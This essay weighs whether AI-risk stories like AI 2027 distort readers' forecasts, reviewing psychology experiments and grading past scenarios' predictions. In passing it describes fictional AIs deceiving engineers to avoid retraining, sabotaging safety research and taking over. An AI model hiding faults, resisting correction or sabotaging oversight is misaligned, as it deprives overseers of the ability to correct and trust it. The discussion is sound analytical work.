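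Sceptics can add that coherence is easy to achieve, because someone else can always write an equally coherent story with a different ending. Scott Alexander hoped that AI 2027 would provoke people to do so, and Lunt responded with rival predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. A single story can also support opposite conclusions. In a parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, alchemists keep trying to make gold although the king has threatened to execute anyone who fails, along with their whole village. Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to stand for aligned AI, but a sceptical reader could just as easily take it to stand for superintelligence, which companies keep promising and may never produce.

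On this view, we can learn about the world from a story only if its events are connected in the way that real causes and effects are. To show that they are, we need evidence from outside the story, and that evidence would be just as good without the story. This is a sound argument against treating a story as proof, but it gives no reason to think the disaster unlikely. If a story contains no evidence, reading it should not change our estimate of how likely the disaster is. Psychologists can test whether people are able to keep their estimates unchanged.

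### Imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than the other group did, although the exercise gave neither group any new facts about the candidates.

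In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major postseason game. They did not predict a better win-loss record, although invitations depend mainly on that record.

Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event likely if it comes to mind easily. Some students in both experiments also had to explain how the imagined outcome came about, but this made no further difference to their predictions. Earlier researchers had thought that the explaining mattered. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read case histories of psychiatric patients and wrote explanations of why a patient might later have, say, committed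 suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In a later study by another psychologist, people who had written explanations for a social theory were still more confident in it a week later.

Someone who writes an AI risk story both imagines an outcome and explains it, while a reader may only imagine it. Carroll's result is a reason to doubt that skipping the explanation protects the reader from being misled, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two small groups of students.

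Imagination can also affect behaviour. In a 1982 study, the psychologists Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter sent experimenters door to door to talk about cable television, which was then fairly new. The experimenters described the benefits of cable to some residents and asked others to imagine enjoying them. Between two and six weeks later, 47% of the people who had imagined having cable agreed to subscribe, compared with 20% of those who had only heard the description.

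Imagining cable television changed what people wanted for themselves, but the two groups did not differ significantly on whether it would become popular. Sceptics therefore overstate the result when they cite this experiment as evidence that stories distort forecasts. For AI, the closer parallel would be someone who changes career after reading a story about a takeover without changing their estimate of the danger.

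### A longer story can look likelier than its ending

None of these participants made a logical mistake, since nobody can prove that a particular estimate of Carter's chances was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, looked for violations of the conjunction rule, which logic alone can expose. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

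On average, the forecasters put the probability of the suspension alone at 0.14% and the probability of the invasion and the suspension together at 0.47%. They rated the longer story more than three times as likely as the event it ends with. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.)

The gaps were smaller on other questions. One group of students put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while another group put the chance of a flood of that size caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%. The forecasters in Istanbul put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil gap was small because anyone who imagines such a fall thinks of high prices anyway. If so, naming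 a cause should raise estimates more when the audience wouldn't have thought of it.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with motives. Students read about a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked the likelihood of several things the police might find out about him. Only 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The figure was 50% when the statement included a motive, that he killed the employee to keep him from talking to the police, even though this excludes murders for any other reason. They report that adding a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself, and not obvious.

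AI risk stories are full of motives like that. In the story of Ferrier, the AI hides its fault so that the engineers won't retrain it. This motive explains why a machine might deceive people, and readers probably find the deception more likely than if they were simply told that an AI will hide a fault. They have learned something if the motive would arise in training, but if the author merely found a motive that fits, they have become more confident without good reason.

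In another experiment, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack at all. Only 29% made the same mistake when the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age. An added detail misled more students when it was plausibly linked to the rest of the description than when it only made the description longer.

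Tversky and Kahneman checked whether people had misread the question as asking how common heart attacks are among men over 55. Students who made the error estimated on average that 45% of all the men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group, asked directly about men over 55, estimated that 59% of them had had one. The first group had evidently not just answered the second group's question, though Tversky and Kahneman think that thinking about it raised the first group's estimates.

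The forecasters in Istanbul have a better defence. No one there saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Poland was under martial law at the time, and the longer question drew attention to a specific way relations could break down. Someone who had not thought of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate after being reminded of it. In that case, the group that saw only the shorter question made the mistake, by overlooking an important cause. The experiment shows that the two groups' answers can't both be right, but not which group was further from the truth. Neither event happened in 1983, but that does little to show which estimate was closer, because both were below 1%.

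Tversky and Kahneman's second worry about scenarios was that people tend to overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps and underrate one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to work if the earlier ones have, fails slightly more often than it succeeds, but success makes a much better story because there is no single way to fail. For the same reason, readers may overrate an AI takeover that follows a clever plan and underrate a messy accident with dozens of possible causes.

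### Too many stories at once

Considering several futures is a natural remedy for a story that draws attention to only one, but it can lead people to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts for almost twenty years, tested a version of this remedy. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, describes the experiment. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, experts first estimated whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%. Tetlock then split the possibilities into many branches, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of bitterness. When the experts gave each branch its own probability, the total averaged 158%.

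The most open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, did worst in this experiment. Foxes draw on many small ideas and readily see the case for opposing outcomes, while hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but the probabilities they gave to the branches added up to 209%, probably because they could see how almost any branch might happen.

Forecasters can't fix this by scaling the numbers back to 100%. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying united. The expert then considers six routes to a break-up at 12% each, which makes 72%, and four ways of staying together that add up to 86%, for a total of 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 leaves the chance of a break-up at about 46%, more than twice the original estimate, because the expert listed more routes to a break-up than ways of staying together.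 Canada is still one country, so the Brier score on this question would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.21. Tetlock's foxes made adjustments of this kind, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

This is a serious warning for anyone who reads many AI risk stories. A reader might give 10% each to a takeover, a military coup, an engineered plague and an economy that escapes human control, without asking how much probability remains for futures in which none of them happens. More disaster stories would make this worse unless someone also wrote down the uneventful futures and checked the total.

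### Scenario work that reduced bias

Other researchers have found that scenarios can make people less sure of themselves. That is usually an improvement, because the right answer typically falls outside the ranges people are 90% sure of far more than 10% of the time. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, reported experiments in which people who built several scenarios tended to widen their ranges for uncertain quantities. He suggested that a vivid story makes a neglected future seem more likely, and that this bias offsets another, people's overconfidence in the future they already expect.

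On that account, Schoemaker and the sceptics are describing the same effect. Widening the range helps someone whose range was too narrow and harms someone whose range was about right. A forecaster can also easily avoid overconfidence by giving a very wide range, such as saying that AGI will arrive between next year and the year 3000, but that forecast isn't much use.

In a 2013 study, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf looked at choices instead of ranges. They studied framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different ways. For example, a plan sounds better when it is described as saving 200 of 600 jobs than as losing 400. They found that framing had less influence on the strategic decisions of people who had worked through scenario planning. This supports using scenarios to choose between plans, but it is little evidence of whether the same people could estimate how likely each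 scenario was.

The best evidence that scenario methods can improve accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the team's members received less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. Each kind of training improved their Brier scores by around 10%, which would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18.

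The improvement is modest, but the researchers measured it against real events. Besides storytelling, the scenario training had forecasters question their assumptions, identify what was driving events, consider the best and worst cases, and make sure that their probabilities added up to 100%, which the probabilities in the Quebec exercise did not. The result supports the training as a whole but doesn't show how much the scenarios contributed.

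Hirt and Markman tried to find out why considering another outcome helps. In three experiments, participants explained either one hypothetical outcome or two, then judged how likely the outcomes were. Earlier researchers had usually told people to consider the opposite, but Hirt and Markman found that other alternatives worked too. In their example, someone has explained why a child's work will improve after moving from special education to an ordinary class. That person could correct for this by explaining why the work might stay the same, without having to explain why it would get worse.

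People who gave a second explanation seem to have realized that the result was less predictable than they had thought, and they went on to consider further outcomes by themselves. But the alternative had to seem plausible. A reader of AI 2027 who then briefly imagines a far-fetched alternative probably gains nothing.

### How far the experiments apply to AI stories

The studies differ in several ways at once:

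| Study | Futures per person | What participants did | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | One | Imagined it, and sometimes explained it | Predictions |
| Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter | One | Imagined it | Attitudes and purchases |
| Tversky and Kahneman, in Istanbul | One | Read a sentence | Probabilities |
| Tetlock, on Quebec | Many | Gave each branch a number | Total probability and accuracy |
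| Hirt and Markman | One or two | Wrote explanations | Likelihood judgements |
| Schoemaker | Several | Built scenarios | Width of ranges |
| Meissner and Wulf | Several | Planned with scenarios | Strategic choices |
| Good Judgment Project | Several | Forecast after training | Accuracy |

People generally found a single future more convincing after they imagined or explained it. Considering several futures tended to help, except when people had to give each one a separate probability. This suggests that a set of scenarios is safer for comparing plans than for calculating probabilities. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments used different people and tasks. An experiment that varied one of these at a time would be better evidence.

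None of the participants in these studies spent an hour or more with one long story whose authors have also published probabilities, as readers of AI 2027 do. A long story has more causal links than a single sentence, so the effect could be stronger, but it also has more places where a reader can stop believing it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer conjunction errors when the details clashed. Hardly anyone made the error about a man who was bored by music and played jazz as a hobby. An odd detail in an AI story, such as the free yachts in Critch's fast version, might therefore make readers trust the whole argument less, even though the argument doesn't depend on it.

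Few of the participants were judging anything unprecedented, either. Americans had held dozens of presidential elections before 1976, and football teams have good and bad seasons every year. The closest case to AI is the break in relations with Moscow, which had not happened since Washington recognised the Soviet government in 1933. That question also produced the largest gap of Tversky and Kahneman's three questions about future events. One question can't establish a trend, but stories could plausibly have more influence when people have no past cases to compare with.

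The ratios from those questions, which ran from about 1.4 for the flood to 3.4 for the diplomatic break, give a rough idea of how much a story might change a reader's estimate of AI risk. If a story multiplied a reader's odds of an AI catastrophe by one of these ratios, a reader who began at 10% would end up between 13% and 27%, and one who began at 0.1% would still be below 0.4%. Nobody has shown that the ratios carry over to AI. If they did, stories would matter most to people who already took the danger fairly seriously.

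Sceptics also have to consider that people who never hear a story may underestimate a risk. Someone asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe may think of killer robots, find them silly and answer 0.1%, without having thought about hacked power grids or companies that no longer understand their own software. A story about either could correct the estimate. The Istanbul forecasters who weren't reminded of Poland may have made this kind of mistake.

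Researchers could try to separate how much a takeover story fills gaps in people's imagination from how much it misleads them. One group would read the story, a second would list every route to a takeover it could think of, and a third would list both those routes and ways people might prevent a takeover. If the story raised estimates of the probability of a takeover no more than the third group's list did, it would mostly be filling gaps. If it raised them much more, sceptics would have better evidence that the telling itself misleads. Neither result would establish the true probability, but the comparison would at least use the right kind of event.

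### What the AI Futures Project concedes, and what might help

The AI Futures Project accepts much of the psychology. In its essay on scenario scrutiny, the group notes that authors who have described one future in great detail may find it easier to imagine than futures they haven't written, and so overestimate its chances. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. Writing concretely can also make authors more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The group calls anchoring too much on one scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing one, because even an author's best guess may not be very likely.

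It also concedes that the form itself hides uncertainty, since a storyteller can't comfortably write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability".

Anchoring affects readers as well as authors. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, felt misled when Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline. Marcus took the change as a sign that AGI was not coming this decade. The AI 2027 team has since moved its forecasts earlier again, so readers who anchored on the postponement made much the same mistake as those who had anchored on the original date.

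The team's proposed remedies are footnotes, supplements, outside reviewers and more scenarios with different starting points. These are sensible, but the experiments support some better than others. Hirt and Markman's results support writing at least one plausible alternative, while the Quebec exercise is a reason not to keep adding branches. The team also believes that writing a scenario removes more confusion than an abstract argument does. Its example of the missing verification technology makes this believable, but the experiments described here did not compare the two.

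In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises readers to become suspicious at the word "and". He thinks the forecasters in Istanbul should have cut their estimate for the longer story by a factor of at least four, and that they might have done better by thinking of other reasons why relations could break down. Hirt and Markman's experiments support the second suggestion. Yudkowsky took the factor of four from the Istanbul experiment, in which the estimate for the longer story was 3.4 times the estimate for its ending. Dividing by four would remove the contradiction, but it might not be the right correction. If the true chance of a suspension was 0.14% and half of that involved Poland, the right estimate for the longer story was 0.07%, and the forecasters needed to divide by almost seven. If their estimate for the longer story was right, it needed no correction, and the other group's estimate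 for the ending was too low.

Changing the question can prevent many conjunction errors. In one version of the heart attack problem, which asked for percentages, 65% of students gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. Tversky and Kahneman then tried three changes:

- When students first estimated what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%.
- When the question asked how many of 100 men had each characteristic, the rate was 25%.
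- With both changes together, it was 11%.

The equivalent for an AI story is to imagine 100 futures in which companies build superhuman AI, then estimate in how many China steals the leading model, in how many people lose control, and in how many both happen. It is then hard to give a bigger number for both events than for either one. This method makes the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate, since there are no 100 futures to survey. It also doesn't work on every problem. In the same study, people were very reluctant to give up the idea that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

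The best forecasters in the IARPA tournament began with how often similar events had happened, then looked at what was special about the case. A reader of AI stories could copy this by writing down a probability before starting the story and justifying any change after finishing it. The starting probability is harder to choose for AI, because people disagree about which past events are similar, but writing it down would at least let the reader see how much the story changed their estimate.

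Averaging several people's forecasts is another remedy supported by evidence. In Tetlock's data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their most extreme mistakes partly cancelled out. An author who has spent a year on one scenario may become a hedgehog. Averaging that author's estimate with those of people who wrote very different scenarios should help, unless they all took their assumptions from the same source.

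## How accurate AI scenarios have been

If events go much as a story described, it didn't mislead readers by raising their expectations. Few detailed AI scenarios are old enough to check. The best known is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, posted in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then admitted that this wasn't literally true.

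### The 2021 scenario

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo year by year. These are some of the claims that readers can now check:

| Claim | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue repays training costs within a year or so | 2023 | It did |
| The US and China fight over chip restrictions | Mid-2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
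| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | 2024 | Neither happened |
| Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into political camps | 2024–2026 | Nothing on that scale |
| AI succeeds at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal | 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| Developers care less about bigger models and more about letting them work longer on an answer | 2025 | Broadly right |
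| Safety researchers tempt AIs to be treacherous, then argue about the results | 2025 | They did |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Billions do, according to Kokotajlo |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he kept asking what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and then "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He imagined "bureaucracies" of several AIs that would write notes to themselves, call on one another and check one another's work. Developers now build agents in much the same way.

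Even a simple claim can be hard to grade. A grader could fairly call Kokotajlo's prediction about the game Diplomacy a hit, a miss or something in between. An AI called Cicero succeeded at Diplomacy in 2022, about three years earlier than he predicted, though by his recollection it played as well as people only if they didn't know it was an AI. He was also wrong about why success at the game would matter. He expected developers to train language models on games to get capable agents, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. Yet useful agents did appear in 2025, as he had predicted.

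The propaganda forecast was a clearer failure. Kokotajlo expected AI to make persuasion and censorship so effective that, by 2026, American liberals and conservatives would use separate technology, and a coalition led by Mormons would have built its own internet. Instead, he says, Elon Musk bought Twitter and plenty of left-wing users stayed. He thinks he was probably wrong, but adds that AI's hidden influence on public opinion could be anything from negligible to as large as he feared, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results. He may be right about that, but the forecast still failed, because separate internets would have been easy to see.

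Someone other than Kokotajlo has tried to count the hits. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) lists every meaningful prediction its author could find for 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The original prints totals of 8 and 6 for the partly right and wrong predictions, but its rows add up to 9 and 7.)

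Getting more than half of the predictions fully right is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo meant to describe only one way things might go. The evaluator also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (not suggested by any trend). Every wrong prediction scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo's mistakes were all among his bolder predictions. But the evaluator spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland. One of the predictions, that in 2022 "the hype is building", was also easy to get right.

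Another grader might also have reached a different total. The evaluator counts the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models as one of the most impressive hits, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is easier to grade because it includes more numbers. The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), which estimates a pace for each measure, where 100% means that events are on the scenario's schedule and 50% means that they are going half as fast. For example, the scenario had a company worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third.

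AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted.

The authors put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they got by grouping related predictions and then averaging the groups. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they were never very uncertain about how much computing power companies would have, but were uncertain about what AI would be able to do with it. This argument is sensible, and the choice makes their forecast look less accurate, but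 a reader who disagrees with it could raise the figure by almost 20 percentage points using the same data.

The grade for METR's time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was at 104% of the expected pace when measured against a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at 66% when measured against the graph the team published, which contained an error.

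The authors judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule. AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and were more useful for programming than for everyday tasks such as ordering a burrito. However, the race between American companies was much closer than in the story, with the leader perhaps zero to two months ahead. Some of the accurate descriptions were easy to get right. The authors admit that the passage about training AIs to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. A reader commenting on the assessment also complained that the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently" without saying how often.

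In April 2026, an outside assessment, *AI 2027 tracker*, sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions and found 14 confirmed, another 13 ahead of schedule or on track, and nine not yet testable. It argues that dangers are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. In the scenario, Agent-2 becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, but about a year earlier Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws. Observer (2026) criticises AI 2027 for placing economic disruption as late as the end of 2026, because graduates were already struggling to find work. Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.7% in late 2025, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused.

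### From 65% to five months ahead

A pace can be turned into new dates. In AI 2027, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes up the whole of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months become 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32, and 33 months become about 51. The same calculation for the other grades gives:

| Pace | Start of the rise | Superintelligence |
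|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| 65% (February 2026) | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 75% (mean of the 15 predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median of the 15 predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 70% (August 2026, low end) | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 90% (August 2026, high end) | March 2027 | May 2028 |

This assumes a constant pace, which the authors did not expect. In February they thought computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly, and the rise in their model moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

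By August they had graded the scenario again and estimated that real events were moving at 70–90% of its pace. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, so almost nothing in 2026 could have proved him wrong.

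METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its old rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, but it is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

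Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes further caveats from the report. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated that as very weak evidence.

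METR's access to unreleased models also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in speed, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that members of METR's team disagreed with each other and that Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis within weeks.

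Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) AI 2027 reaches this speedup about five months later. On this one measure, the world took about 19 months to get as far as the scenario does in its first 24, roughly 125% of the scenario's pace.

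The scenario also has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. That figure covers only software, while METR's estimate of 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from bigger computers. If half of all progress comes from better software, making that half 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast, which is below 1.7.

The "five months ahead" estimate depends heavily on which value in METR's range is used. If the overall speed-up is only 1.3 times, the bottom of the range, the same rough conversion puts AI's contribution at about 1.2. The fictional OpenBrain was already at about that level in early 2026, when its AIs made software research 1.5 times as fast and so overall progress 1.25 times as fast. On that figure, reality would be most of a year behind the scenario. If the overall speed-up is three times, the top of the range,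 AI's contribution would be about 2.4 and reality would be even further ahead of the scenario than Lifland and his co-authors calculated.

Less than three months earlier, the team's own model had implied that this result was unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave under a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result this unlikely about once in 25 forecasts. Suppose the authors had thought there was a 10% chance that a rival model was right, and that model gave the result a 40% chance. After seeing the result, they should have thought the rival slightly more likely to be right than their own model. If they suspected that METR's estimate was too high, they should have shifted less toward the rival.

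Their forecasts moved a long way. Their simpler methods now put a superhuman AI researcher somewhere between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Because these methods rely heavily on data from one company, they are less independent than they seem. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the same report. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

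In February the team had rated AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. They had little evidence at the time. A randomised trial by METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, while Anthropic's staff reported that the tools doubled their coding speed. The change from behind schedule to ahead may therefore reflect better measurement as well as faster progress.

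### Forecasters and a sceptic over the same period

Formal forecasters also made predictions for 2025. Epoch AI, with the AI Futures Project and the group that ran the survey, reviewed the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
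| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks and missed in both directions on the others. Like AI 2027, they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They did much worse than AI 2027 on revenue, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the scenario came out months after the survey opened, and the survey gave people an OpenAI figure from August 2024 that was already out of date. Tripling the correct total of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, still too low but closer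 than the median.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and 65% for AI acting autonomously. All three levels went up. The medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but the result fits a pattern in the rest of the survey, where people predicted test scores better than consequences for the world.

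In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made slightly less accurate short-term forecasts than people who expected them later, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. We therefore can't use one year of accurate short-term forecasts to decide whose long-term view to trust.

Lunt, a programmer who thinks AI 2027's timeline is far too fast, registered predictions that by the end of 2027 AI will not have automated AI research or outperformed most programmers. Lunt also predicted that making a video game of 2025 quality will still take longer than a month, whereas in AI 2027 a month is enough by July 2027. Other predictions on the list are that people will widely accept that language models have reached a plateau, and that no committee with real power to pause AI will discuss doing so. Lunt argues that language models are good at recall and step-by-step reasoning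 but bad at making useful new connections, and that their design prevents them from improving much at this. However, Lunt also expects AIs to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games.

The deadline is still more than a year away. METR's estimate counts against Lunt's prediction that AI will still not be "meaningfully" improving itself, although "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. Many of the other predictions are that something dramatic won't happen, and such predictions come true in most years, whoever makes them. But they can fail. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions in August and found that at least one had already failed because AI improved too quickly. The prediction was that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, and an AI had finished one in about 50 hours.

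### How much a good record proves

We remember *What 2026 looks like* because its predictions held up well. If 200 people had written scenarios in 2021 and each had a 1% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Nobody knows of 200 such scenarios, so luck is a weaker explanation than this calculation suggests. Kokotajlo challenged future critics to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The challenge was fair, but so few people were writing scenarios that winning it wouldn't prove much.

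Predictions that AI would advance faster than it did get less attention. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and a few others at AI companies had expected AGI by now. Kokotajlo thinks far more people made the opposite mistake and dismissed AGI as science fiction for years. He may well be right, but neither he nor Collier had a count. AI 2027 is less affected by this selective attention, because it became famous before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

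Predictions from one story also tend to be correlated, so 35 of them amount to fewer than 35 separate tests. If language models improve quickly, then revenue, users, investment and hype will probably all rise together, and an author who predicts the first correctly needs little more insight to predict the rest. Statisticians can estimate the equivalent number of independent predictions with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of predictions and r is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.2, 35 predictions are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones.

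The accuracy of a scenario's early chapters is also weak evidence about its later ones. A reader who believes the full AI 2027 story, including the takeover, and one who expects AI to become an ordinary profitable industry would both have expected better coding agents and higher revenue in 2025. Suppose events like those of 2025 had a 30% chance if the first reader is right and a 25% chance if the second is. Someone who initially gave the takeover story a 10% chance and the ordinary industry a 90% chance should now give the takeover story about 12%.

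The end of AI 2027 also makes a different type of claim, since it depends on an AI's goals, whether a committee votes to stop it and how two governments negotiate. The evaluator of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the impression that its technical predictions were more accurate than its predictions about society, and the failed propaganda forecast was about society. The 2021 scenario doesn't test predictions like those at the end of AI 2027, because he published it only as far as 2026. He had drafted a 2027 in which AI takes over, but he never finished it.

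Collier asked him how much his record should persuade people of AI 2027. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological changes, including new AI designs and an intelligence explosion. His record is a good reason to take him seriously on what companies will do next with existing technology, but a much weaker reason to accept his account of Agent-4.

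### A fair test

To find out whether scenarios predict well, someone would have to collect them before knowing which ones succeed. A test might work like this:

1. An organiser recruits 100 authors with a wide range of views, including people who expect AI to stall, and publishes all their scenarios on the same day.
2. Every author also answers the same 50 questions with probabilities. Some questions are about technology and money, and others are about politics and the early steps of a takeover, such as whether a company will catch its AI sabotaging safety research.
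3. The organiser groups related questions and fixes their weights before any results come in, so that nobody can argue afterwards about 65% and 84%.
4. Two graders who don't know the authors' names mark the answers separately and publish how often they disagreed.
5. A simple baseline answers the same questions by assuming that every trend continues at its recent rate and that whatever has never happened still won't.

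Scenarios should be judged by how much they improve on the baseline of extrapolating existing trends. If the baseline has a Brier score of 0.20, an author who scores 0.18 has reduced the error by 10%, and one who scores 0.22 has increased it by 10%.

This would identify good forecasters, but it wouldn't show whether writing stories had helped them. To test this, the organiser could randomly assign half the participants to write a scenario before answering and the other half to spend the same time on the questions alone. If the first group did better, Kokotajlo would have evidence that working through a story improves a forecast. Few people entered his team's competition, so finding enough authors might be the hardest part.

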